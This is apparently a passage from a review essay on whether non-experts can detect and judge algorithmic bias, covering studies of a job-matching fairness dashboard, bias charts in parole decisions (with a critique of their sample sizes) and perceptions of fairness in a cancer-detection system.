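In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether people without technical training can find bias when shown figures for different groups. Their dashboard, FairAware, describes an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers by comparing their skills with those each job requires. The participants were 35 human resources workers and 35 job seekers.

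The data covered 10,000 invented candidates, and the researchers built in three disadvantages:

- Women had two fewer skills on average and were more likely to have a gap in their CV.
- People aged 54 and over also had two fewer skills, and got limited credit for their experience.
- People who did not speak the local language were slightly less likely to have higher qualifications.

The algorithm matched people by skills, so an explanation for one woman would have listed the skills she lacked and not her sex. FairAware instead gives four measures for each group and combines them into a score:

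- **Group balance** compares the group's rate of suggestions with the average.
- **Impact ratio** divides the group's rate by that of the best-off group. For the immigrants at Anna's bank, it would be 0.65.
- **Consistency** is how often similar people get the same result.
- **What-if fairness** is how often the result would change if only the protected characteristic did.

Participants chose a characteristic, such as age, and had to name the group that faced the most bias. Of the 70 participants, 42 named the right group. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "women", though some of them had probably identified the right group. The other 14 were wrong: eight gave vague answers, four named the wrong group, one named a measure and one didn't know. Verheyden and colleagues report one combined result, so it is unclear whether people were more likely to miss the disadvantage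 for women, older people or those who did not speak the language.

People who spent longer on the task did better, and successful participants were somewhat younger. Years of experience in human resources made no difference. Results on a test of how well people understood the dashboard made no difference either, probably because the dashboard displays the groups with the worst scores, so a user can point to one of them without knowing what the score means.

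The median score on that test was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards. In the second test, 43 people picked the correct meaning of an impact ratio from a list, but 16 of them got no marks for explaining it in their own words. People's confidence in their understanding had a correlation of 0.51 with how familiar they already felt with such measures, but only 0.26 with their test results. The 28 people who named the page of explanations as one of the most helpful parts scored 45.0% on average, compared with 45.3% for everyone else.

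In another task, which was closer to looking for a proxy, participants had to find out which other characteristics might have contributed to the bias. FairAware has a diagram for this, but only 10 people used it, and 16 called it the least helpful part of the dashboard.

### Charts of bias in parole decisions

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans, half of them Black and half white, to grant or deny parole to candidates whose profiles came from the Florida data. The researchers had balanced the profiles so that sex and ethnicity were unrelated to reoffending. They put a chart of the AI's bias beside each case.

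Each participant decided 8 cases alone, 16 with a recommendation from an AI, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which ethnic group this harmed, and how much each item of data contributed. The order of the three parts varied between participants.

| Average per participant | Alone | With AI | With AI and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy between men and women | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
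| Difference in accuracy between ethnic groups | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Difference in parole denials between ethnic groups | 27.1 points | 18.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | – | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Most differences between groups were significantly smaller when people had the chart than when they decided alone, and Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer. The chart did not significantly reduce agreement with the AI, and it made the platform significantly harder to use.

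The conclusion about fairness is doubtful because participants decided four times as many cases with the chart as they did alone. With 8 cases, four for each group, a single mistake changes the accuracy for one group by 25 points. With 32 cases, it changes it by about 6. The study ignored the direction of each person's difference, so random mistakes could not cancel out across participants. For someone with no bias at all, the expected difference is

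$$E\left|\frac{A}{n}-\frac{B}{n}\right|$$

where $n$ is the number of cases for each group, and $A$ and $B$ are the numbers decided correctly. At 60% accuracy, this is about 27 points for 8 cases in total, 19 for 16 and 14 for 32. The differences in accuracy in the table are no larger than that.

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and found no significant effect from the number of cases. But the calculation suggests chance could account for most or all of the improvement. The gap between men and women also shrank about as much as the gap between ethnic groups, although the charts showed only ethnic bias. Repeating the study with equal numbers of cases would help show how much of the improvement was due to chance.

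The result on over-reliance is also hard to interpret. The recommendations were right half the time by design, so a participant who ignored them would have agreed with about 50%. Agreement was not far above that with or without the chart. The charts came from a random number generator, so they could not help anyone tell good advice from bad, and the study doesn't show what people would do with true information about bias. Participants also often misread the charts. They were right about the amount of bias 65% of the time and about which group it harmed 60% of the time.

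### People who see a difference and accept it

Someone who reads the figures correctly still has to decide whether a difference between groups is justified. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary system for detecting cancer in two groups, Race A and Race B. In one question, a model trained only on Race A was 88% accurate, and one trained only on Race B was 78% accurate. Participants then rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

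- 88% accuracy for both groups
- 83% for both groups
- 88% for Race A and 78% for Race B

When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred a final system that treated the groups equally. When their accuracy differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. It was generally rated above even the system that gave both groups the better result, though that finding was statistically weaker. If the group with the better results also had 3 or 20 times as much training data, participants had no significant preference, perhaps because they blamed the data for the difference.

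People may therefore take an existing difference as natural unless they have a reason to doubt it. Someone who learns that Anna's bank accepts 44% of immigrants and 68% of other applicants might conclude that immigrants are a worse risk. The whole difference comes from the question about the address, but the two rates don't show that. To see this, an adviser would need the reasons for refusal broken down by group.

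### Judging other people's cases

The participants in these experiments were not challenging decisions about themselves. Most were crowd workers judging strangers, and most of those who rated the cancer system had some technical training. The job seekers who used FairAware were the most similar to people affected by such decisions, and they did about as well as the human resources staff. But they judged invented candidates, and nothing depended on their answers.

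*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with five styles of explanation, in which a favourable outcome affected perceived fairness more than the style did. If a bank asks customers whether its explanations seem fair, their answers may therefore depend mostly on whether they got a loan.

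Refused applicants may also be more suspicious than crowd workers. That could help them notice real discrimination, but it could also lead them to suspect it where there is none. The loan experiment can't show how often people raise false alarms, because its AI was biased in every version, so calling it unfair was always correct.

Anna knows her own finances better than the participants knew those of strangers, but she sees only one decision, while they saw ten or twenty. The participants could also overrule an AI with a click, while she would have to complain or go to court. None of these experiments measured whether an explanation led anyone to do either.
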